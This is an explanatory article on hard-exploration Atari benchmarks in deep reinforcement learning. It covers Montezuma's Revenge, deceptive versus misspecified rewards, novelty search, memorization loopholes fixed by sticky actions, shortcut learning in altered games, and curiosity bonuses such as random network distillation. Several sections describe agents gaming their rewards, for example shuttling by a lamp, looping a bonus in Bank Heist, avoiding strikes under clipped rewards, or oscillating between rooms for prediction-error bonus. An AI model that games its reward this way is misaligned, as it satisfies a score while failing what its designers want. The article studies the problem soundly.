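# Hard-Exploration Benchmarks in Deep Reinforcement Learning and What Solving Them Revealed

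## Sparse, deceptive and misspecified rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which behavior earns the most reward. This works well when rewards are frequent and lead the program roughly toward its goal. In a hard-exploration problem, rewards are so rare, or so misleading at first, that ordinary trial and error fails. Two Atari games from the 1980s, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, became the standard tests of whether a program can explore well enough to succeed anyway. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) reported scores above those of expert human players on both games, using an algorithm that keeps an archive of the places it has visited.

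Researchers judge these programs by the game score, which is also what the programs maximize. In a table of results, a program that found an unwanted way to collect points would therefore look the same as one that had learned to explore.

In reinforcement learning, the learning program is called the *agent*. At each step it observes the current *state* of its environment (or part of it, such as the screen), picks an *action*, and receives a new state and a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, often with some randomness. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for how likely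 each next state is, and a reward function $r(s, a, s')$. This description doesn't specify what the reward is for, so someone has to decide that when writing the reward function.

An agent can learn only from differences in reward between episodes, so it must happen upon an episode that earned more than the others before it can make similar episodes more likely. Researchers call this search exploration. In its simplest form, the agent mostly follows its current policy and occasionally takes a random action.

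### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software on which most of this research runs. It wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent sees the screen, 160 by 210 pixels at 60 frames a second, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is normally the change in the game's score since the previous frame. The software can also save the emulator's full state and reload it later, which matters a great deal for Montezuma's Revenge.

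Bellemare and colleagues wanted a test of general competence, and they liked commercial games partly because no AI researcher had shaped the tasks to suit an algorithm. But this also meant that the rewards were scores that game companies had designed to entertain people.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a pyramid with 24 rooms per level. To leave the first room, the agent must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and backtrack to open one of two doors, according to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). The key gives 100 points and the door 300, and nothing else on that route earns points. The agent loses a life if it falls off a platform or touches the skull that patrols the floor. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts the key about 70 decisions from the start.

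Random actions are unlikely to reach a reward that requires a long sequence of correct choices. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of a chain of $N$ choices, each with two options, one of them right. An agent that picks at random completes the chain with probability $2^{-N}$, which is 1 in 1,024 for $N = 10$ and about 1 in $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for $N = 100$.

In 2012 the emulator ran at up to 6,000 frames a second. With one decision every four frames, a random agent would need about seven seconds on average to finish the chain of 10, and some 200 billion times the age of the universe to finish the chain of 100. Ending each attempt at the first mistake would cut the longer time by a factor of about 50, to roughly 4 billion times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times as fast could finish a chain only about ten choices longer in the same time.

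The chain is hard both because it is long and because it gives no reward for partial success. An agent that gets 99 choices right and misses the last one receives zero, the same as an agent that fails at the first choice, so it cannot tell that it came close. If each correct choice earned a point, the same chain would be easy, because every failed attempt would reveal one more correct choice, and an agent that remembered what it learned would finish within 101 attempts.

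Montezuma's Revenge is easier than the chain in that many different button sequences reach the key, but harder in that it has 18 buttons instead of two, so plugging 70 into the formula would be misleading. Experiments with the real room still follow the same pattern. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports a run of A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, that lasted 72 hours and more than 200 million frames. The agent consistently scored 0 and tended to die almost immediately. With added rewards for reaching hand-picked spots in the room, the mean score rose to 400, the value of the key plus the door, and the agent regularly got out. It could evidently handle the ladders and the skull, but had lacked rewards along the way.

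Planning inside the emulator does not solve this problem. Looking ahead one second means considering $18^{60}$, or about $10^{75}$, action sequences. Ecoffet and colleagues note that UCT, a strong tree-search method, scores 0 on the game even when it uses the emulator as its model.

### Telling a bad search from a bad reward

$R$ denotes the reward the designers specified, and $U$ denotes what they want, which need not exist as code. For an Atari game, $U$ is roughly what a person watching would call playing well.

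A reward $R$ is *sparse* when it is zero for almost everything the agent does, so random actions rarely produce a nonzero reward. The key and the door are a clear example.

A *deceptive* reward is an $R$ whose small early gains lead away from the behavior that would earn the most $R$. The policy that collects the most $R$ is also good for $U$, but an agent that makes small changes and keeps those that raise $R$ ends up with a different policy.

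A *misspecified* reward is an $R$ that the agent can maximize through behavior its designers did not want. The best policy for $R$ scores poorly on $U$, even though some other policy would score well.

Whether a reward is deceptive depends on the search method, because it depends on where the agent starts and what counts as a small change. The same reward may not be deceptive for a better search method. Misspecification is a mismatch between $R$ and $U$, which exists regardless of how an agent searches or whether one ever plays.

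Deceptive and misspecified rewards can lead to the same behavior. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot sent to find survivors in a disaster area. Survivors are few, so the reward is sparse. If the designers also penalize damage to the robot, early exploration mostly brings penalties, and the robot may learn to stay where it is. Ecoffet and colleagues call this deception, which is correct if the reward for finding a survivor outweighs the penalty for the likely damage. If the penalty is large enough, however, staying put is the best policy for $R$, and the reward is misspecified.

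The Atari game Tennis was an early real example of deceptive reward. In the 2012 tests, an agent that did nothing outscored every learning agent because it never played and so lost no points. An agent needs fairly elaborate behavior to earn its first positive reward. Winning still scores higher than never playing, so a better learner should get past the deception.

### A corridor with both problems

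Suppose a corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a door in cell 10. The agent starts in cell 2 carrying a parcel. The designers want it to take the parcel through the door, so $U$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. A policy assigns one move (left, right or stay) to each of cells 0 to 9, and the episode ends at the door or after 200 steps. $R$ gives 100 points for reaching the door and subtracts 1 for every step to the right, which is uphill and drains the battery. Cells 0 and 1 each hold a coin worth 1 point, which can be collected only once.

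The agent starts with "stay" everywhere, changes the move in one cell at a time, and keeps a change if $R$ goes up. Setting cell 2 to "left" earns the first coin, and setting cell 1 to "left" earns the second. After that no single change helps, and the agent stays in cell 0 with 2 points. Reaching the door requires "right" in eight cells, and the seven partial versions of that route score between −1 and −7. The complete route delivers the parcel and scores 100 − 8 = 92, more than any other policy, but the agent's single changes don't lead to it, so this $R$ is deceptive. There are only $3^{10}$ = 59,049 policies, so an agent that tries them all solves the problem.

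Suppose the designers now try to draw the agent away from the wrong end by adding a lamp in cell 8 that gives 3 points each time the agent enters the cell. The one-change-at-a-time agent still finishes in cell 0 with 2 points because it never gets near the lamp. If the designers also let it try every straight walk, it goes through the door and scores 95 points. But changing the action in cell 9 to "left" now raises the score, because the agent then shuttles between cells 8 and 9 until time runs out. It enters cell 8 a total of 98 times, gaining 294 points and losing 103 for steps to the right, which leaves 191. No policy scores higher, even though this one never delivers the parcel.

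| What the agent searches | Score, no lamp | Parcel delivered | Score, with lamp | Parcel delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 2 | no | 2 | no |
| Every straight walk | 92 | yes | 95 | yes |
| Every policy | 92 | yes | 191 | no |

With the lamp in place, $R$ was misspecified from the start, but weak search hid the problem. Somewhat better search even helped, and harm came only when search was good enough to find the shuttle. Someone who saw only the scores would mistake 191 for the best result in the table.

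This predicts that in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and other hard-exploration tasks, better search will overcome deceptive rewards but can worsen the effects of misspecified ones. If a stronger explorer raises the score and also does more of what people wanted, the earlier problem was sparse or deceptive reward. If the score rises while the wanted behavior stalls or disappears, the reward was misspecified. Checking this requires a measure of $U$ separate from the score, which Atari results seldom include. Machado and colleagues warned in 2017 that in some games an agent can maximize its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal, but they still used the score as their measure because other researchers did.

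### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

Pursuing a goal directly can make it harder to reach, a problem known as deception. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed programs by selection and mutation, had studied it since the 1980s, before deep reinforcement learning existed. The exploration literature builds on the experiment in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008).

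Small neural networks were evolved to steer a simulated robot through two-dimensional mazes, one harder than the other. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. Each attempt lasted 400 time steps, and ending within five units of the goal counted as a solution. In the ordinary version of the experiment, fitness was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal, so selection favored robots that ended close to it. Both mazes had dead ends that ran toward the goal and stopped short of it, and in the hard maze a robot had to pass through regions of much lower fitness to reach the goal.

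The rival method, *novelty search*, ignored the goal. It scored a robot by how far its end position lay from those of other robots, taking the average distance to the 15 nearest:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i), \qquad k = 15,$$

where the neighbors $\mu_i$ came from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that had been novel in their time. A robot that crashed into a new wall did well. One that crashed where many had crashed before did badly. A third version assigned fitness at random, as a control. Each version got 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 robots tested in each run.

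| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty of end position | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random fitness | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, about a third of the 56,334 needed when networks were scored by their distance to the goal. In the hard maze, scoring networks by distance worked no better than scoring them with random numbers. Every method used the same algorithm to evolve the networks, so the results differed because of what each method selected for.

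This is a clear case of deception as defined above. The robot with the highest possible fitness stands on the goal, where the experimenters wanted it, and a better search method removed the problem. The experimenters could confirm this because they tested every robot against the goal itself, separately from the novelty score that drove the search. Atari agents normally have no such separate test.

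Novelty search works less well when the environment offers many pointless new things to do. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so robots could keep reaching new positions in the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100, a difference too small to be meaningful. The method did tolerate crude measurement. When end positions in the same square of a grid were treated as identical, novelty search still solved the maze almost as quickly on all but the coarsest grids. Lehman and Stanley both later worked on Go-Explore, which also groups similar states together and keeps an archive of them.

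### Exploits, faults and loopholes

When a strong search algorithm finds an unexpected way to score, people tend to call it "cheating" or "hacking", whatever the cause. Asking what someone would have to fix helps distinguish these cases.

A *score exploit* raises the score without doing what the task was meant to test, in a game that works as its makers intended. Fixing it requires changing the reward. Examples include the shuttle under the lamp and the loops of small rewards that Machado and colleagues mention.

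An *environment fault* is a bug that makes the game, simulator or emulator behave differently from how its makers intended. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) found a previously unknown bug in Montezuma's Revenge, more than forty years after the game came out, and had to add a rule to keep their search from using it. This kind of fault should be fixed in the program, and the reward may be sensible as it is.

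An *evaluation loophole* is a test rule that lets an agent score well without the ability being tested. The original Arcade Learning Environment was fully deterministic, so an agent could memorize one good sequence of button presses and replay it without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues therefore recommended making the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action. A memorized sequence may play the game very well by its makers' standards, but the researchers wanted to know whether the agent can react to what it sees.

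The categories partly overlap. A bug that adds points to the score is both an environment fault and a score exploit, and fixing it removes both. The loophole case shows that a benchmark has two sets of designers, and that what the game's makers wanted from a player can differ from what the researchers wanted from a test.

### The game as a test in 2026

Researchers still use Montezuma's Revenge regularly, but the name now covers quite different tasks. Mhammedi and Cohan call it and Pitfall standard benchmarks for systematic exploration, and report a mean score of 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge with a search that restores saved emulator states during training. Lintunen and Machado's agent learns from one continuous stream of play, without restoring states. They use a set of ten Atari games where progress has been slow, and find that all the agents they compare still struggle on the set as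 a whole. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) uses the game to test whether an agent can discover reusable skills. *TopoExplore* (2026), a new exploration method, reads the level, room and keys held directly from the console's memory, domain knowledge that an agent playing from the screen would have to work out.

*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin et al., 2026) uses only the first room. Episodes last at most 500 steps, and the maximum score is 400 points. This reasonably tests whether an agent can cope with a sparse reward, but a perfect score is little evidence of how it would perform in the level's other 23 rooms.

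Researchers can now also alter the game. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and easily modified version of the Arcade Learning Environment, lists 13 optional changes to Montezuma's Revenge. Most alter the world, for example by removing enemies, lighting the dark rooms or making falls harmless. One alters only the reward, by adding a bonus for killing enemies with the sword. Experimenters can use a change like this to find out whether an agent's odd behavior comes from the reward or from the search.

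## Memorized action sequences in the Atari emulator

The Atari emulator is deterministic because the console it imitates had no hardware for generating random numbers, so a memorized sequence of button presses works every time. Researchers call such a sequence an *open-loop* policy, unlike a *closed-loop* policy, which responds to what happens. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the emulator, still warns in its documentation that agents can reach state-of-the-art scores by memorization alone.

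### The Brute

Machado and colleagues used the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit determinism, to measure how well memorization can perform. The Brute builds a tree in which each node represents the full sequence of button presses and screens so far in a game. In a deterministic game, an action taken at a given node always has the same result, so the algorithm needs to try it only once. It works backward from the ends of the branches, giving each node the value of the best continuation found so far. It then follows the best known route, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better route. It learns nothing about skulls, ladders or missiles, and it treats identical screens reached by different button presses as unrelated nodes.

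The Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games in an earlier comparison with different test rules. Machado and colleagues ran the Brute for 50 million frames on five games, first in the deterministic emulator and then with *sticky actions*, which sometimes repeat the previous action. They compared it with DQN, the deep reinforcement learning algorithm that first reached human-level scores on many Atari games. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

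| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic emulator, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost at least 62% of its score on every game, and 96% on Asterix, while DQN never lost more than 11%. The Brute's scores fell even though it had also trained with sticky actions, because the same action at the same node could now lead to different screens. The tree kept branching until almost every episode reached a state the algorithm had never visited.

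### No-op starts and sticky actions

The older remedy for memorization is the *no-op start*. The test program resets the game, picks a random whole number from 0 to 30, and does nothing for that many steps before the agent starts playing. Enemies and moving platforms have shifted by then, so a sequence memorized from the usual start may fail. Machado and colleagues reproduce results showing that random no-ops badly hurt the performance of an agent that had evolved in the deterministic games.

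This only works against an agent that has memorized a single sequence. The numbers from 0 to 30 give 31 possible starting positions, and the game is as deterministic as before once it starts. A five-minute game at 15 actions a second has 4,500 actions, so memorizing a sequence for every starting position takes 31 × 4,500 = 139,500 actions. Five bits can encode any of the 18 possible actions, so all the sequences fit in about 87 kilobytes. The agent needs to look at the screen only once, to identify its starting position.

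The agent may need only one memorized sequence instead of 31 if it always waits until step 30 before playing it. After 12 no-ops, for example, it can wait 18 more steps and reach the same state that 30 no-ops would have produced. If it can act only every fourth frame while each no-op lasts one frame, it needs four sequences. In Freeway, according to Machado and colleagues, the no-ops have no effect.

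Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game. If the agent chooses action $a$, the emulator executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed on the frame before. Agents usually choose once every four frames, and the emulator draws again on each frame until the new action gets through. A change of button therefore comes at least one frame late a quarter of the time, and fails to register within its four frames only once in 256. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

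A player who watches the screen would hardly notice these delays, but they add up over a memorized sequence. The chance that 20 button changes all happen on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 1 in 315. Some late presses do no harm, but each one can slightly change the course of the game. If each button change is counted only as on time or late, five changes already allow $2^5 = 32$ versions of the game, one more than the number of no-op starts, and 100 changes allow about $10^{30}$.

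Machado and colleagues also considered replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, but a single wrong move can be fatal in games such as Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and dies by jumping off. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before it reaches the edge, and the emulator will probably register the release in time.

Sticky actions were meant to leave the scores of agents that don't rely on memorized sequences unchanged, and they nearly did for DQN on these five games. Wider tests found somewhat larger drops. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework that uses sticky actions by default, reports that they usually lower the scores of both DQN and its stronger successor Rainbow, though Rainbow stays ahead. A lower score doesn't prove that an agent had been memorizing, since imprecise controls also make some games harder.

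### Why a different reward would not help

Researchers wanted agents that react to the screen, but maximizing the score produced agents that memorize action sequences. This is not a case of misspecified reward, because no change to the reward function can fix it. The reward $r(s, a, s')$ depends only on the state, the action and the next state. In a deterministic emulator, replaying a reactive agent's recorded button presses leads through the same states and therefore earns the same reward under any reward function.

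A person watching the two games would not see a difference either. Researchers can detect memorization only by changing the test conditions, so it is a loophole in the evaluation, and sticky actions are the right kind of fix.

Whether a memorized route counts as success also depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. Memorizing the route to the key in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't show that an agent can handle a skull that arrives half a second early, but an algorithm still had to solve the exploration problem of finding that route among a vast number of failures. Researchers still dispute whether an algorithm that will later face a randomized emulator may first explore in a deterministic one, as Go-Explore does.

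### The record with and without sticky actions

*Agent57* (2020) reported the first agent to score above the standard human baseline on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. Its tests used no-op starts without sticky actions. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, tested a later version of Go-Explore with both. For that reason they left Agent57 out of their main comparison, along with every other agent tested only with no-ops, and put its scores in a supplement. Seven of the eleven games there are:

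| Game | Best earlier score with sticky actions | Agent57, no sticky actions | Go-Explore, sticky actions | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 9,352 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 18,756 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 79,717 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 19,214 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 44,200 | 19,671 | 12,326 |
| Skiing | −10,386 | −4,203 | −3,660 | −4,336 |
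| Bowling | 69 | 251 | 260 | 160 |

Go-Explore scored higher than Agent57 on seven of the eleven games, despite the harder test, and lower on the other four. The significance of its 6,954 points on Pitfall depends on whether results without sticky actions count. Go-Explore was the first algorithm to score any points on the game with sticky actions, but Agent57 had scored nearly three times as many without them.

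The table doesn't show how much Agent57 gained from the easier rule. Ecoffet and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that turning sticky actions off made Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall much easier for one variant of Go-Explore, so the gain could be large. However, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes MEME, a successor to Agent57 that beats the human baseline on all 57 games with sticky actions on throughout training and testing. Agent57's general approach therefore probably did not depend on memorization, although its scores might well have been lower with sticky actions. Agent57 also trained on more frames than Go-Explore (100 billion versus 30 to 40 billion), but Go-Explore could reload saved emulator states while exploring.

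### Measuring agents against world records

A "superhuman" score may be less impressive than it sounds, even when earned with sticky actions. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, noted that the usual human baseline is far below what the best players achieve. On a scale where random play is 0% and the baseline is 100%, the median world record across 58 games is about 4,400%, while Rainbow's published median was about 200%.

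They therefore redefined 100% as the world record. On this scale, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20%. When they retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal for losing a life, the median fell to 2.61%, and the number of games on which it beat the record fell from two to one. They changed the three rules together, so the drop can't be attributed to sticky actions alone. The drop is nearly as large as the gap they measured between DQN and Rainbow, which represented several years of research.

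The time limit also affects the score. Some papers stopped games after 5 minutes and others after 30, and on easy games where the agent never dies, the longer limit alone multiplies the score by six. World records often took hours of play. Without a practical time limit, Rainbow's median was 2.83%. The best agent in the study, an improved Rainbow, reached 3.13% and beat the record on four games.

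A median of about 3% is far from superhuman play, even though a world record is a demanding comparison. The record is the best game by the best player, while the agent's score is an average. These agents also date from 2019, before Agent57 and the later version of Go-Explore. Memorization is not needed to explain how the earlier claims arose.

Toromanoff and colleagues also found a real case of reward misspecification, introduced by researchers. To make games with different scoring comparable, many agents train on *clipped* rewards, which count any gain as +1 and any loss as −1. In Bowling, a perfect game gives one large reward of 300 points, which clipping turns into 1. Knocking down a few pins at a time gives many small rewards, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. The problem was visible in the game score because the score was separate from the reward the agent maximized.

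In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and it collected this bonus over and over until time ran out, ending with a poor score. The bonus was a deceptive reward, because better play would have earned more points.

### Altered games after training

Sticky actions vary the timing of the agent's moves, but the game itself stays the same. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a way to alter the games. Their source code is proprietary, so the software overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used HackAtari to make the games easier. They tested agents that had been trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with a 25% chance of repeated actions, on the altered games without further training.

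The clearest case is Pong, where the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height predicts the ball's height well. In the altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. The ball moves as before, so the change doesn't hurt a player who watches the ball. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21.

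| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent pauses | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

PPO and IMPALA are two other standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. IMPALA held up best, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the main comparison. Some altered games led to higher scores. For example, when the flying enemies in the shooting game Star Gunner were held still, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000.

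About 130 people each played one of the same 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, they played the original for 15 minutes and then the altered version for 15 more. Their average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because they always played the altered version last and could keep learning, while the agents' policies were fixed. But the humans' extra practice can't explain why an agent that crossed a busy road 27 times failed to cross one where the cars had stopped.

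These agents reacted to the screen, since sticky actions would otherwise have made them fail. But many had learned a *shortcut*, a cue that happens to predict the right action in the training game. The evidence for this is strong in Pong, because the change breaks one specific link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. The other drops in score are harder to interpret. A neural network may fail on a screen with stopped cars simply because it has never seen one, and the score doesn't show which cue it had relied on. Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels coped well with changes of color but still failed on most changes to the way the game works.

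Like memorization, shortcuts let an agent score well without learning the intended skill. In Pong, while the opponent behaves as usual, an agent can earn as many points by following the opponent's paddle as by following the ball, so researchers can't distinguish the two strategies by reward. They can do so by testing agents on altered games, and this kind of testing is still in use. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its agents on altered versions of 13 Atari games.

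The reward may also play a part in Kangaroo. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey at the top of the screen, but punching monkeys also earns points, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritize fighting over the rescue. Without the monkeys, those points are gone, so some drop in score is unavoidable. But the path to the joey is also clear, and reaching the joey still earns points. PPO's score of 0 means that it typically reached neither the joey nor any of the fruit along the way.

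## Curiosity bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge

An agent that never reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge has nothing to learn from, so many researchers add a second reward for reaching new or surprising states. They call it an *intrinsic reward*, or exploration bonus, because the algorithm computes it instead of reading it from the game. The agent then maximizes

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{game}} + \beta \, r_t^{\text{bonus}},$$

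where $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. Most bonuses depend on visit counts or prediction errors, though some newer methods derive them from a language model. If a bonus works, the long unrewarded route to the key has small rewards along the way.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th visit to a state, so it is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. An agent that visits one state 10,000 times receives about 199 in total, while one that visits 10,000 different states once each receives 10,000. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of samples $n$ grows.

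Plain counting fails on Atari because the same screen rarely appears twice. If the skull stands one pixel further left, the screen is new, so almost every state has a count near zero. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* therefore introduced the *pseudo-count*. It comes from a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Suppose the model gives the current screen probability $\rho$, and probability $\rho'$ after training on that screen once more. If the model were simply counting, these would equal $\hat N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, where $\hat N$ is the count for this screen and $\hat n$ the total. Solving for $\hat N$ gives

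$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If the probability the model assigns to a screen rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2. If it only rises to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model had little left to learn from the screen. A screen that resembles earlier ones gets a positive pseudo-count even on its first appearance.

The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, where $\hat N$ is the screen's pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for a new screen and 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100. With this bonus, a DQN agent learned within 50 million frames to travel consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, when most published agents still averaged close to zero.

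### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the density model with an arbitrary prediction task. Their method, RND, works as follows:

1. Create a neural network with random weights, called the *target*, and never train it. It turns each screen $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$.
2. Create a second network, the *predictor*, whose output $\hat f(x)$ should match the target's.
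3. When the agent reaches a screen, pay it the squared difference $\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$ as a bonus.
4. Train the predictor on the screens the agent has visited, so that similar screens pay less in future.

The target's outputs are arbitrary, but the predictor can learn to match them, and neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples grew. A predictor could in principle learn to match the target on every screen, which would remove the bonus from places the agent had never seen, but ordinary training did not generalize that far.

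The researchers also had to decide how to treat the curiosity bonus when the agent dies. If future bonuses stopped at "game over", the agent would be discouraged from risky jumps toward unexplored rooms, so they let it count bonuses from later games as well. They counted the game's own points only within a single game. Counting them across games would have misspecified the reward, because the agent could have collected an early reward, died on purpose and started again.

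All runs used sticky actions, and most lasted 1.97 billion frames. In the main comparison, RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. A longer experiment averaged 7,570, and one of its runs visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and reached 17,500 points, the highest score in the study. With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, the mean rose to 10,070. Passing the first level remained rare. Ecoffet and colleagues, reviewing bonus methods in 2019, reported that one method solved it in 10% of its runs.

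Agents trained on the RND bonus alone, without the game's points, consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. The first room is a weaker test than its reputation suggests. Burda and colleagues report that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the room once every few million. They also report that several algorithms without special exploration reliably reach about 2,500 points; the bonus mattered most beyond that score.

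Results on other hard games were mixed. RND scored 1,859 on Venture, where PPO scored 0, and 8,666 on Private Eye, where PPO scored 105. It did about as well as PPO on Solaris, did not consistently beat it on Gravitar, and found no positive reward in Pitfall.

### The noisy TV

An exploration bonus is a reward function, so it can be misspecified. Researchers want the agent to learn about its environment, but many bonuses reward prediction error, which also comes from randomness. Suppose an agent watches flips of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1. Its best prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time, so a squared-error bonus gives it 0.25 per flip forever, even after it has learned all it can about the coin. A television showing static would attract the agent for the same reason, and researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*.

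*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested how a television affects a curiosity-driven agent. The agent started in a maze of nine rooms, in the room farthest from the goal, and earned 1 point for reaching it. With that reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a TV and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently if training ran long enough. One version of the bonus excluded things the agent couldn't control, but this didn't help because the agent's own action changed the channel.

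*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes a similar problem with firing, an action that changes the view without taking the agent anywhere. Its method judges novelty by the number of steps between observations. The view after a shot is only one step from the view before it, so it doesn't count as new and earns no bonus.

Montezuma's Revenge has its own version of the noisy-TV problem. In the RND study, Burda and colleagues also tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, keeping the rest of the method the same. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions, which add randomness to prevent memorization, made it impossible to know at the boundary whether one more step would carry the agent into the next room, so the prediction error never went away and the agent kept earning the bonus. RND avoids this problem because its target network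 always gives the same output for the same screen.

The agent that moved between rooms averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND. Burda and colleagues had to examine the agent's behavior to find the cause of the low score, because an agent that collected the key, opened a door and then failed to find anything else could also score 400.

Count bonuses can also favor useless variety. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but inspecting it permanently switches off a display. If the agent keeps the display on instead, it can watch random digits and colors, but there is nothing to learn from them because they follow a known rule.

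After an inspection, nearly every observation is the same, so the count bonus shrinks, whereas playing with the display spreads the agent's visits over more kinds of observation. Over 64 steps, inspection earns at most about 16 in total bonus, while playing with the display can earn about 23. Viteri and colleagues prove that over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes this bonus skips the inspection. The proof shows that better optimization would not fix this mistake, but it concerns a tiny world built for the purpose, so it doesn't establish how often agents in ordinary games would make it.

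### Dancing with skulls

RND removes the reward for random noise, but Burda and colleagues still often saw its agents keep interacting with dangerous objects after collecting all the points they knew how to get reliably. The agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience.

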